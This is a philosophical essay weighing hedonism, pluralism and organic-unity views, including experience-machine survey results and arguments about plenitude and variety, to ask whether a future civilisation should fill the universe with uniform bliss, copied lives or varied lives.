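The best-known modern objection to hedonism involves a much richer life than an oyster's. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick's 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, offers a lifetime inside, with no memory of having plugged in. Other people can use machines too, so nobody has to stay outside to help them. If only experiences matter to our welfare, we should accept, but Nozick expected most people to refuse.

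A refusal does not prove hedonism false, since people can want things that aren't good for them. According to the encyclopedia, the argument is best read as an inference to the best explanation, on which so many people care about living in contact with reality because such contact is part of a good life. The argument then fails if there is a better explanation of their refusal.

People may refuse Nozick's experience machine for several other reasons. They may worry that it will break, or feel unable to abandon their families, despite instructions to ignore both. They may also have status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave different versions of the scenario to first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 preferred reality.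 About a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the terms of the offer. Philosophical training doesn't seem to prevent such mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2018 study by Guido Löhr that found that, among people who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople showed failures of imagination.

### Reversing the choice

In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed testing for status quo bias by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. Someone who values reality should refuse to enter and choose to leave. Someone who cares only about pleasure should enter the machine, which is more pleasant, and stay there. Someone attached to whatever life they already have should refuse both to enter and to leave.

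Felipe De Brigard tested reversed scenarios on 72 undergraduates, 24 for each version, and published the results in 2010. Each student was asked to imagine being told that their whole life had been a simulation, and that they could either leave or stay and forget the conversation. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, students were told nothing about their real life in one version. In another, they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, and in the remaining version they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

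This design makes the machine the status quo, so it may just reverse the bias. Weijers tried to balance the two options with a story about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences came from the machine. Participants judged which life would be best for Boris from now on. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and put it to 81 people recruited online. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked Americans recruited online about entering a machine themselves. A separate group answered the same question after being told that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own.

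| Choice | Experimenter | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | Weijers (2013) | 79 | 84% |
| Leave the machine for an undescribed life | De Brigard (2010) | 24 | 54% |
| Leave it for prison | De Brigard (2010) | 24 | 13% |
| Leave it for wealth in Monaco | De Brigard (2010) | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, with the machine far more pleasant | Weijers (2013) | 77 | 45% |
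| Boris, with both lives equally happy | Rowland (2017) | 81 | 90% |
| Enter a personal machine | Weijers (2018) | 140 | 58% |
| Enter it after family and friends have entered theirs | Weijers (2018) | 101 | 32% |

The fall from 84% to 54% suggests that attachment to one's present life explains part of the resistance to Nozick's machine. It can't explain all the resistance, because more than half of De Brigard's students would leave the only life they had known for a real one they knew nothing about. The comparison is also rough, because De Brigard never tested Nozick's own version, the two groups of students came from different countries, and in a group of 24 each student accounts for about four percentage points. The often-quoted figure of 13% is especially misleading as a measure of status quo bias because it comes from the prison version, and people who value reality highly may still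 not value it enough to go to prison for it.

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people who leave the machine may also lose everyone they know. This makes De Brigard's results harder to interpret, because apparent attachment to the status quo may be attachment to particular people, even if those people turn out to be simulated.

Weijers's scenarios break the shift into smaller steps. Between Nozick's version and the Boris case, the share favouring the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Of these, 16 came from removing distractions from the story, 12 from choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 from giving the stranger a past divided between machine and reality. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce status quo bias, so the bias could account for more than 12 points, but it's unlikely to account for the whole change.

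### How much pleasure is reality worth?

The 55% of Weijers's students who recommended the machine to Boris need not have been hedonists. Someone who moves to a dull city for a much better salary may still care about living somewhere interesting. Rowland points out that many people could likewise value reality in itself but think a large gain in pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results fit this explanation, since far more students would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison.

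When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of the 81 participants chose reality for Boris. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses the study because participants had no option to say the lives were equally good. That is a flaw, but Rowland also asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 indicated the choice made no difference.

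Weijers and Nicholls (2018) describe a more serious difficulty, the "Freebie Problem", in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*. When two options are identical except that one has an extra benefit with no drawback, that benefit can distort people's judgement. Even someone who is 99% sure that reality has no value in itself has a reason to choose it if they lose nothing by doing so, just as one might accept a free lottery ticket. So although Rowland's result is good evidence that people lean towards reality, it is poor evidence of how much reality matters to them.

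The original Boris case is more useful for that purpose because choosing reality means giving up pleasure. Even there, 45% of the students thought he should give up a far more pleasant life for a real one. Weijers's later surveys suggest that much of what people want from reality is other people, since the share choosing to stay outside fell from 58% to 32% once family and friends were gone. That result gives hedonists only limited support. The machine supplied convincing, improved versions of those people, so anyone who stayed out for the sake of the real ones wanted more than the experience of their company.

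De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, continues to argue that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's experience machine, and cites users who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But people in Second Life meet other real people and can become friends with them, which the machine does not guarantee.

### Pleasure without a world

These machines all provide adventures, conversations and apparent achievements, so a person who would happily enter one might still reject hedonium. Inglis (2021) argues in *The Universal pure pleasure machine* that this makes them poor tests of hedonism. Inglis's alternative connects everyone to a machine that supplies pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

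That is the closest any of these experiments comes to Uniform Bliss, and it counts against the claim that most people are hedonists at heart. But respondents had to imagine existing people, themselves included, giving up their lives and relationships. Some of the opposition may therefore come from loss of self or attachment to the status quo, neither of which applies to new minds made from spare matter. A better test would have respondents choose whether a distant, empty galaxy should contain pure pleasure or an equal amount of pleasure in richer lives. To avoid the freebie problem, it would also have to vary how much pleasure would be lost by choosing the richer lives.

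Even if reality does matter in itself, Nozick's experience machine is an objection to simple bliss but not to repetition. The people in Copied Lives can have real friends, make real things and hold true beliefs about the world around them. The objection gives them no reason to mind that the same friendships and achievements exist a million times elsewhere.

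## Whether many kinds of goods rule out a tiled future

Someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine for the sake of real friends or real work may think that welfare contains more than pleasure. On objective list theories, it also contains other goods, such as knowledge, so understanding the tides improves a fisherman's life a little even if the subject bores him. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's list consists of pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

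Frankena's list of things with intrinsic value is much longer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives it in full. Besides Hurka's five goods, the list includes life, health, beauty, a just distribution of goods and evils, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and novelty, and a good reputation. The entry notes that the list omits wilderness and animal species, which some philosophers also value for their own sake.

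Most philosophers who have written about intrinsic value have been pluralists of some kind. G. E. Moore thought it absurd to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one that had slightly less pleasure but also had knowledge, love, virtue and the enjoyment of beauty. Few people would disagree, but the difference in pleasure here is small, and someone who agrees with Moore might still choose the world of pure pleasure if it contained a million times as much pleasure as the other.

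### Why people value so many things

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation for the length of such lists. Natural selection favours genes only according to how many copies they leave. An animal that understood this could work out what to eat and whom to help, but nobody had an explicit concept of genetic fitness before the twentieth century. Brains evolved separate rewards for things that had tended to help our ancestors reproduce, such as sweet food, sex, allies, status and the discovery of truths. Once humans could plan, they planned how to get these things, and they still want them when the link to reproduction is gone, as in sex with contraception. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". His complexity-of-value thesis is that humans want many different things for their own sake and no short formula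 captures them all.

A hedonist can accept this history and still reject the thesis. If those rewards are all kinds of pleasure, then a sweet apple and a solved puzzle are both means to pleasure.

Yudkowsky answers this in *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, another essay from 2007. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science could not compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take them. He grants that people tend to do what makes them happy, but denies that happiness must be their only reason. A writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache wants the pain to stop, but may also want to finish an article. Reducing all value to happiness would require showing that nothing else ever counts as a reason.

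Yudkowsky's response to the pill shows that he wants discovery itself, but like a refusal of Nozick's machine, it doesn't prove that discovery makes his life better. The evolutionary story is also about humans, while the minds in the four futures could be new. A preference theorist could build minds with one desire instead of a thousand. An objective list theorist would reply that those minds lack knowledge and friendship, which are good for them even if they don't want them, but that reply relies on the list rather than on evolution.

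### Which goods survive copying

Even if the pluralists are right that there are many kinds of goods, nearly everything on Frankena's list, including friendship and achievement, can still exist in Copied Lives. Even "adventure and novelty" can, because it seems to mean novelty for the person concerned. A child who sees the sea for the first time has a new experience, even if a trillion identical children are looking at identical seas.

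A few goods are harder to copy. Yudkowsky wants scientific discoveries to be genuine. If a discovery has to be something nobody has found before, at most one copy can discover a given theorem, and perhaps none does if they all prove it at the same moment. If it only has to be something the discoverer could not have learned from anyone else, every isolated copy discovers the theorem. Similarly, someone who values the existence of each species may think that a second planet with the same plants and animals adds no more value of that kind. Pluralism therefore counts against copying only if its list of goods includes one that a copy cannot supply again.

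### Adding goods and balancing them

Whether pluralists can reject even Uniform Bliss depends on how they combine the goods. The simplest method is to add them. Suppose a civilisation is designing one life and has 100 units of resources. A unit of pleasure takes 1 unit of resources and a unit of knowledge takes 4, and both are equally valuable. The best plan is then to produce 100 units of pleasure and no knowledge. So a pluralist who adds can end up favouring Uniform Bliss, as McTaggart's argument implied. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, worries that simple pluralism could likewise make a life of eating chocolate or rolling in mud ideal if the pleasure was intense enough.

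Another method is to reward balance. Hurka's *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987) discusses the idea that a life with a mixture of goods is better, other things equal, than a life specialised in one. On this view, the more pleasure a person already has compared with knowledge, the more a little extra knowledge is worth. Hammerton's *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* illustrates the trade-off with two goods. A life with 5 units of each may be better than a life with 3 units of one and 8 of the other, even though its total is 10 rather than 11.

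A simple formula that gives this result, though it is neither philosopher's own, is

value = √(pleasure × knowledge).

Hammerton's balanced life then has value 5 and the lopsided one about 4.9. Applied to the life that costs 100 units, the two methods disagree sharply:

| Plan | Pleasure | Knowledge | Value by adding | Value by balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pleasure | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
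| Half the resources on each | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Equal amounts of each | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| All knowledge | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The best life by the balancing formula has four times as much pleasure as knowledge, because knowledge is harder to obtain. Hurka similarly concludes that most people should specialise moderately, given the benefits and drawbacks of concentration. Charles Darwin, whose health allowed him at most three hours of work a day, reportedly told one of his daughters that if he could live his life again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought nobody would want Darwin to have given up his work on the origin of species to be able to enjoy Wordsworth. Hammerton suggests that Darwin was right about his own welfare and Rashdall was right about what made Darwin's life meaningful.

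None of this gives the civilisation a reason to make its lives differ. Its designers have to find the best mixture only once, and with a trillion units of resources it can then create ten billion copies of the best-balanced life, for a total value of 250 billion. If it gave half of them a different mixture, say 40 units of pleasure and 15 of knowledge, the total would fall by about 1%.

A pluralist might object that the balance should hold across the whole world, not within each life. Then the civilisation could use half its resources for blissful minds that know nothing and half for learned minds that feel nothing. The world would contain 500 billion units of pleasure and 125 billion of knowledge, and the formula would again give 250 billion. If resource use is linear, such a plan never needs more types of mind than there are goods, so Frankena's whole list would require a few dozen types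 at most.

### Enjoying what is good

Balancing views weaken the case for pure pleasure but do not always defeat it, because on some of them, as Hurka points out, an immense amount of pleasure could still make a life ideal. Hybrid theories of welfare can be stricter. Parfit suggested that pleasure and objective goods might have little or no value apart but great value together. Their combination would then be an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Yudkowsky similarly holds that discovery has full value only if it is real and somebody takes joy in it.

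A hybrid theory also requires the pleasure to be about the right thing. Hurka imagines a person who reads poetry without enjoying it while enjoying a piece of chocolate. That person has pleasure and poetry at the same time but gains nothing from the combination, because the pleasure isn't in the poetry.

If pleasure has no value without a worthwhile object, hedonium has no value in any quantity, and Uniform Bliss is worthless. But the smallest thing with value might still be very small. A mind that understands one short proof and delights in it seems to qualify. If such minds produce the most value for the resources they use, and their value adds up, a hybrid theorist should fill the universe with them. That future would contain more than the single good of Uniform Bliss, but it would lack the rich lives of Copied Lives.

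### How large the tile has to be

Copying a single person, as in MacAskill's Homogeneity, is harder if that person's happiness depends on having friends who are quite different. A reader commenting on the Forethought newsletter argues that the copies must either be deceived about their relationships or live in a dull world where they never meet anyone unlike themselves. Either way, they would be worse off than the original. The reader concludes that variety is good for the people who live with it, and that the distribution of types has no value of its own.

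For example, two different friends might have welfare 10 and 8 and use one unit of resources each. Two copies of the happier friend would enjoy each other's company less and have only 7 each. The mixed pair therefore yields an average of 9 units of welfare per unit of resources, compared with 7 for the matched pair. So someone who adds up welfare should choose the mixed pair, and then copy it.

How large the tile must be depends on how different friends must be from each other. Two people who start as exact copies will differ once they have lived apart, and after ten years they might have plenty to tell each other. If a good life also needs teachers, rivals, strangers and foreign cities, the smallest adequate tile could be a planet. Häggström's illustrative figure of 10²⁴ flourishing beings in the Milky Way would then mean 100 trillion identical planets of ten billion people each.

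The commenter on MacAskill's follow-up to the Forethought draft who proposed copying whole communities thinks this is much easier to accept, and says that copies of an improved Earth are "not obviously worse than a more pluralistic world". This seems to describe people's reactions accurately, since a copied Earth has real friendships, rival schools of music and ten billion different lives. The reaction has at least two possible explanations. People may have originally objected to false or stunted relationships, which a copied planet avoids. Or they may have objected to the lack of variety, and a planet contains about as much variety as anyone can imagine, so any further loss is hard to feel.

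We can separate these explanations by comparing 100 trillion identical planets with 100 trillion different ones. In both cases, people are equally happy, have equally good friends and never have contact with other planets. Someone who prefers the different planets values variety for its own sake, and enlarging the tile has only made the objection less vivid. We can also shrink the tile from a planet to a town of a thousand people who all have good friends and the same welfare as before. If the copied town seems worse than the copied planet, a concern for friendship cannot explain why.

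### Pummer's lopsided lives

Pluralism also faces an objection unrelated to copying. In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) considers lives that contain vast amounts of knowledge, friendship and satisfied desire, but no pleasure and a great deal of pain. Enough pain seems to limit how well such a life can go, however much knowledge it contains. Hedonism implies this limit, but a pluralist who adds up the value of different goods has to deny it, because on that view enough knowledge would outweigh any amount of pain.

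The pluralist could impose the ceiling as a special rule. Suppose that no pleasureless life with 1,000 units of pain can have a value above 10, while lives with less pain have no limit. Take two pleasureless lives, one with 1,000 units of pain and the other with 999.99, and give both the same enormous amount of knowledge. The first cannot rise above 10, while the second can become a million times better because it has 0.01 fewer units of pain. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity and finds it very hard to believe. Calling the threshold vague may not help, because some leading theories of vagueness still imply a sharp line somewhere. Requiring each piece of knowledge to come with enough pleasure does not help either, since "enough" introduces another threshold.

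The square-root formula has the same defect. A life with a trillion units of knowledge and no pleasure has value 0, but adding 0.0001 units of pleasure raises its value to 10,000.

Pummer also considers a limit that the other goods' contribution to a life approaches gradually. In his example, a life with 100 units of pleasure gains 699 units of well-being when its other goods rise from 5 units to 200, but only 0.009 when they rise from 500 to 20 million. Pummer thinks it implausible that such a huge difference should matter so little. Such a limit can also favour making more lives. In the example, 200 units of other goods contribute 999 to a life, and no amount can contribute more than 1,000. Two lives with 200 units each therefore gain 1,998 together, about twice what one life could gain from all 400.

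Someone who values balance has a better reply, because balance gives a reason for the limit. Suppose the formula is

value = (pleasure × knowledge) / (pleasure + knowledge) − pain.

A life with 1 unit of pleasure can then gain at most 1 from any amount of knowledge, so knowledge cannot make up for 50 units of pain. A tiny change in pleasure or pain never makes more than a tiny difference to the total. Extra knowledge does become almost worthless when a person has far more knowledge than pleasure, but a believer in balance should expect this. Someone with 20 million units of knowledge and 100 of pleasure would benefit more from extra pleasure than from extra knowledge.

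A pluralist could instead deny that pain imposes a ceiling. Pummer replies that the ceiling is even harder to deny for a life of severe pain at every moment. Pummer thinks there could be beings who learn and love a great deal despite constant agony, for instance if everything that now feels pleasant to a happy scholar felt painful while the rest of the scholar's mind stayed the same. But such a being is so unlike us that our judgements about its welfare may be unreliable.

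Pummer suspects that these difficulties could push theories of welfare back towards hedonism. But hedonists have a similar problem with mild pleasures. Anyone who would choose Haydn's life over the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, seems to believe that the value of very mild pleasure has a limit too. Pummer acknowledges the parallel and replies that the value of longer-lasting pleasure is more certain than that limit. A hedonist who agrees must choose the oyster's life if it is long enough, and conclusions like this lead many people to pluralism.

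The revised balancing formula gives pleasure no value without knowledge, which many pluralists will find too severe. They could instead add a tenth of a unit of value for each unit of pleasure, whatever else the life contains. The best life will then include some knowledge as long as a unit of knowledge takes less than ten times the resources of a unit of pleasure. If it takes more, these pluralists should put all the resources into pleasure and choose Uniform Bliss.

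## When a whole is worth more than its parts

A pluralist who adds up goods can favour copies as firmly as a hedonist does, because adding up goods doesn't account for how they relate to one another. Those relations can add value, as when the set-up of a joke and its punchline are worth little apart but a good deal together. If the value of a future also depends on how its parts combine, the budget argument is incomplete.

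G. E. Moore gave this idea its classic form in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). According to his principle of organic unities, we must not assume that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. Moore's main example is someone's awareness of a beautiful object. He thought a beautiful object has little value, and perhaps none, if nobody is aware of it. Awareness alone doesn't have much value either, since people are often aware of dull things. But awareness of something beautiful has great value, far more than the two parts seem to have when added together.

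In *The Ideal*, the book's last chapter, Moore separates the value that arises purely from a combination from the total value of the result. His distinction amounts to a formula:

V(whole) = v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ + A

Each v is the value a part would have on its own, and A is the value of how the parts combine. A can be positive or negative. One of Moore's examples is the punishment of a wrongdoer. Suppose a crime has value −10, the criminal's suffering has value −4, and the fact that the suffering punishes the crime has value +6. The total is −8, which is bad, but better than the −10 of the unpunished crime. People who reject retribution will set A at zero, so for them the punishment only adds a second evil.

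The philosopher W. D. Ross applied the principle to pairs of people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it better for a good person to be happy and a bad person unhappy than the other way round, even though both cases contain the same amounts of virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness. If he was right, an organic unity can extend across separate lives, as it must for variety between lives to have this kind of value.

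A world contains wholes within wholes, which creates a risk of double counting. Three independent goods with values 10, 20 and 30 have a sum of 60, but anyone who also counts each pair as a further part will get 180. One remedy is to work in stages:

value of a life = value of its experiences + A(life)

value of a world = value of its lives + A(world)

A lifelong friendship might raise A(life), and Copied Lives would repeat that value a million times. Only A(world) can make Varied Lives better than Copied Lives.

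On the invented totals used earlier for a trillion units of resources, variety must be worth more than 50 billion to put Varied Lives ahead of Copied Lives, and more than 550 billion to put it ahead of Uniform Bliss. With ten times the resources, both gaps would be ten times as wide. So if the value of variety has a fixed upper limit while all other value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation with enough resources should still choose Uniform Bliss.

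Moore's principle also leaves open which arrangements are good. The philosopher C. D. Broad observed that two pleasing tunes can make a cacophony when played together. Someone might find a trillion minds sharing one feeling magnificent, like a colonnade of identical pillars, and so give Uniform Bliss the highest A(world).

### Judging a world by itself

Moore tested whether something has intrinsic value by imagining it existing entirely alone and asking whether its existence would be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes how he compared two worlds without minds, one with mountains, rivers and sunsets and the other horribly ugly. Moore judged the beautiful world better, though in his 1912 book *Ethics* he denied that beauty has any value by itself.

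Strictly speaking, a pleasure cannot exist alone, because somebody has to feel it at some time. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, therefore prefers the philosopher Noah Lemos's version of the test, in which we think about the thing as such and ignore everything else. To judge variety this way, we have to think about a whole population, because inspecting the minds in Varied Pleasures one at a time would never reveal A(world).

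### Two different goods

Franz Brentano, who wrote about value before Moore did, held that two different goods can make a better whole than two of the same kind. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm called this principle *bonum variationis*, the good of variation. In his example, contemplating a beautiful painting is slightly better than contemplating a beautiful piece of music, yet contemplating both seems better than contemplating the painting and another exactly like it.

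Adding fixed values for the painting and the music can't produce this result. Let p and m be the values of contemplating the painting and the music. Since the painting is slightly better, p is greater than m. But if the mixed pair is better than the matched pair, m + p must be greater than p + p, so m must be greater than p. Someone who accepts Chisholm's judgement therefore has to change how the budget argument combines its welfare numbers, because correcting the numbers can't repair it.

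Brentano's principle favours Varied Pleasures over Uniform Bliss and Varied Lives over Copied Lives, as long as the varied units are not too much worse than the best one. It gives no reason to prefer complex units to simple ones. The principle is most convincing when one person enjoys both goods. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) presents the corresponding claim about a life, that it goes better if its days differ. Variety within a life raises separate questions, since one person can remember and compare the days. In the four futures, different minds would enjoy the different goods, and those minds might never meet. If one stranger admires the painting in Lima while another hears the music in Oslo, it is much less obvious that the world would be worse if both admired identical paintings instead.

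### Where the extra value belongs

Suppose the painting is worth 10, the music 9, and the combination an extra 3. The mixed pair is then worth 22 and the matched pair 20. Hurka's "Two Kinds of Organic Unity" (1998) distinguishes two ways to understand the extra 3. It may belong to the combination, while the painting and the music keep their original values. Or the parts may change in value, so that the music is worth 12 when it accompanies a painting.

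Moore had to attribute the extra value to the combination, because he believed that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what it is like in itself, so joining it to something else could not change that value. Philosophers who let the parts' values change can always reach the same totals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they have to decide which part's value changes. The music's value could rise to 12, the painting's could rise to 13, or a second painting could be worth less than the first because it is a repetition. Each explanation makes the mixed pair worth more, and it is hard to see what would make one of them true and the others false.

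The choice still affects how we should feel about the parts. If a villain's suffering turned from bad to good because he deserved it, we should simply be pleased by it. On Moore's version, we can be satisfied that justice is being done and still be pained by the suffering, which seems more fitting. Similarly, in Copied Lives, if each copy's joy loses value because others feel the same joy, we should care less about each copy. On Moore's version, every copy's joy keeps its full value, and we should regret only the missing variety. This seems closer to what troubles people, since few would think less of a child's delight on learning that a child in another galaxy had felt exactly the same.

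*Two kinds of holism about values* also defends Moore against the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who thinks a part's value can vary with its surroundings. One of its arguments is that Dancy's approach multiplies values needlessly, because it has to give the same thing a new value for every whole that contains it.

### Nozick's unity in diversity

Nozick, who invented the experience machine, proposed a more ambitious theory in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He suggested that a thing's intrinsic value is largely its degree of "organic unity", the extent to which it unifies diverse material. (Moore used the same term in a different sense.) A good painting unites many shapes and colours, and a good scientific theory explains very different events with a few laws. On this theory, increasing either diversity or unity adds value if the other does not decrease.

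On this theory, a whole's value depends on how well its parts work together as well as how varied they are. A skip full of random objects is more varied than a violin, but the violin's parts work together. The table applies Nozick's idea to a single unit and to the whole world in each of the four futures.

| Future | Unity in diversity within each unit | Unity in diversity across the world |
|---|---|---|
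| Uniform Bliss | Very little, since there is almost nothing to unify | Very little, since everything is alike |
| Copied Lives | A great deal | Little more than one life contains |
| Varied Pleasures | Very little | Great diversity but hardly any unity |
| Varied Lives | A great deal | A great deal, but only if the lives are connected |

The last row depends on whether the people in Varied Lives are connected to one another, which the description doesn't specify. A million different people might share a history, read one another's books and argue about the same questions, or they might live in a million sealed rooms. Brentano's principle supports both versions, while Nozick's theory clearly favours the shared civilisation. Varied Pleasures fares badly because a moment of sweetness and a moment of relief in separate minds do not form anything larger.

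Nozick's theory rules out copying only if the unity of the whole world counts. If only lives count, and their value adds up, the best plan is again to copy the best life. The theory also has trouble explaining why a well-organised tyranny over many different peoples would be bad. Such a tyranny is diverse and may be more unified than any free society, so something other than unity in diversity, such as the welfare of its people, has to count against it.

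### The principle of plenitude

The idea that a good world needs many kinds of things is much older than these theories. In Plato's *Timaeus*, the divine craftsman who makes the cosmos is good and free of envy, so he wants other things to share in goodness. After creating the gods, he says that the heavens will be incomplete until they contain every kind of mortal creature. In the third century, Plotinus described reality as overflowing from a perfect source through ever lower levels. He compared people who complain about the lower levels to spectators who criticise a play because its characters are not all heroes. The play, he argued, would be worse without its servants and yokels.

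Thomas Aquinas gave the principle a more exact form in the thirteenth century. He argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that God made many different creatures because no single one could adequately represent divine goodness, so that each might supply what another lacked. His commentary on Peter Lombard's *Sentences*, a medieval theology textbook, includes a comparison close to the choice between the four futures. An angel is better than a stone, but a universe with angels and other things is better than one with only angels. Aquinas adds that the perfection of the universe depends on the diversity of natures in it and not on the number of individuals that share one nature, so adding more angels of the same kind, if that were possible, would not make up for a lack of stones.

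Leibniz made a similar point in section 124 of the *Theodicy* (1710), replying to the suggestion that a good God would have filled the world with only virtue and reason. Leibniz thought that multiplying only the noblest thing would be a kind of poverty, and asked whether it would be reasonable to own a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, to sing only the airs from one opera, or to eat nothing but partridge.

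These examples are less helpful than they look. Extra copies of Virgil are useless to someone who has already read the poems, but a thousand copies would be valuable to a thousand readers who had none. The minds in Copied Lives are more like the readers than the books, since each enjoys its life for the first time.

The theological arguments also depend on premises that few people in the present dispute share. Aquinas valued diversity because he thought creatures represent God. Without that premise, we need another reason to think a stone adds anything to a universe of angels. Plotinus used the principle to defend a world that contains wickedness and pain, which suggests the principle can justify too much. If completeness is good in itself, adding every kind of misery might improve a future that already has every kind of joy. MacAskill avoids this problem by asking only for a range of worthwhile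 lives.

The historian Arthur Lovejoy named the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). He traced two claims that usually appeared together: everything that can exist does exist, and a world is better the more kinds of things it contains. Lovejoy thought this attempt to explain the universe failed, because much of what exists seems accidental. That is a good objection to the first claim, but it does not refute the second, which is the only one a civilisation needs when choosing what to build.

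A believer in plenitude would not be fully satisfied with any of the four futures. Varied Lives, for example, leaves out the moment of warmth in an empty mind, which is also a kind of good. On this view, the best future would include every kind of rich life and every kind of simple pleasure, so it would contain a little of Uniform Bliss.

### The unlived moment and the first David

In his draft for Forethought, MacAskill argues for plenitude without appealing to God. He imagines a moment of love or creative insight more wonderful than anything humans have experienced, for which people would give up years of ordinary happy life. He then supposes that another moment is very slightly better and uses the same resources. A civilisation that maximises total welfare would repeat the better moment almost endlessly, and nobody would ever experience the first one. MacAskill considers this a tremendous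 loss.

The example is persuasive partly because giving up very little welfare would prevent the loss. If the better moment has welfare 1,000,000 and the other has 999,999, replacing one repetition lowers the total by 1. Anyone who gives even slight weight to variety would make that exchange. But the example supports a second replacement much less strongly, because by then somebody has experienced the neglected moment.

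MacAskill's case also seems to lose its force when the experiences are bad. Nobody regrets that a world of endless torture lacks a slightly milder kind of torture. If half the victims suffered the milder kind instead, the only relevant change would seem to be that they suffered less. A defender of variety can reply that only variety among good things is good, but a hedonist will see the contrast as further evidence that we value variety only because it usually pleases us.

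MacAskill makes a related argument about what he calls realisation value, the special value that some things have because they exist at all. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have had more value than any of its replicas, and each further replica seems to add less. The first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. MacAskill argues that if art, species and achievements have this sort of value, it is natural to think that lives or experiences have it too. Someone who believes that only welfare matters can also use the idea, by saying that the *David* was special because it made a new type of experience possible.

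However, a replica differs from the *David* in more than coming later. Michelangelo had to imagine the figure and work out how to carve it from a difficult block of marble, while the maker of a replica only has to measure it. Later travellers to the South Pole had maps and knew that the journey was possible. To test whether being a repetition matters in itself, suppose that two sculptors, on planets that never make contact, carve exactly the same statue a century apart. The later sculptor shows just as much imagination and skill. If the later statue seems as great an achievement as the earlier one, then we think little of replicas because their makers copy someone else's work. The people in Copied Lives do not copy one another's work, even though a designer has copied them.

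A further difficulty is that, on Moore's strict view, being first can't affect a statue's own intrinsic value, because it is a fact about the statue's relation to other statues. A follower of Moore would have to say instead that the *David* improved the world's whole collection of art more than a replica could.

Even if first instances have special value, this falls well short of an argument for a varied future. A civilisation with a trillion units of resources could use a thousandth of them to create one instance each of a billion different pleasures, and use the rest to make copies of warmth. If those pleasures have an average welfare of 0.9 and warmth has 1, total welfare would be 999.9 billion, compared with 1 trillion in a future of only warmth. Nearly everything in that future would still be a copy of one thing. To avoid this result, one has to hold that later copies also add less and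 less value, as MacAskill does.

### Whether the extra value is real

Zimmerman doubts that Moore's organic unities exist. The main example in his paper is John's pleasure at Mary's pain. Pleasure seems good, but this malicious pleasure seems bad. If John's being pleased has value +5 and the malicious pleasure has value −10, the combination must supply −15. Zimmerman describes several ways to do without that mysterious −15:

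- The whole may have a part that we overlooked, such as the inappropriateness of John's emotion, and that part may be bad enough to account for the total.
- The value of John's being pleased may depend on its context, so that it was never +5 in this case.
- The bare fact that John is pleased may be too thin to have any value, good, bad or neutral, until we know what pleases him.

Zimmerman favours the last explanation for malicious pleasure. Lemos, who defends organic unities, objects that John's being pleased is surely preferable to Jane's being in pain, even if we know nothing else about them. He concludes that these bare facts must have some value. Zimmerman replies that we prefer the bare fact about John only for the sake of the fuller facts behind it.

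This treatment of malicious pleasure is hard to apply to variety. If we did apply it, the value of a mind's bliss would depend on what every other mind in the universe was feeling. Pleasure at someone's pain is a different mental state from innocent pleasure, but a moment of warmth is the same state whether or not a distant mind shares it.

A more natural explanation is that we have overlooked a part. Varied Lives may contain the value of its lives and, as a further part, the value of their variety. Ross resisted this kind of move because he thought that the way elements stand together is not itself another element. But both descriptions give the same total, so someone who counts variety as an extra part still agrees with Moore that a varied world can be better than a uniform one. Zimmerman admits that he has not settled whether organic unities exist, and he is unsure whether anything important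 depends on it, since both sides usually agree about the value of the wholes.

A more threatening objection is that, even if Moore's formula is right, A(world) is zero. Shuffling a pack of cards well almost certainly puts it in an order that no pack has ever been in before, but nobody thinks this makes the universe better. A new pattern that nobody enjoys seems to be worth nothing. Defenders of variety can reply that they value new kinds of happy experience, each of which somebody enjoys. But hedonists point out that in a world of isolated minds, nobody benefits from the difference between those experiences.

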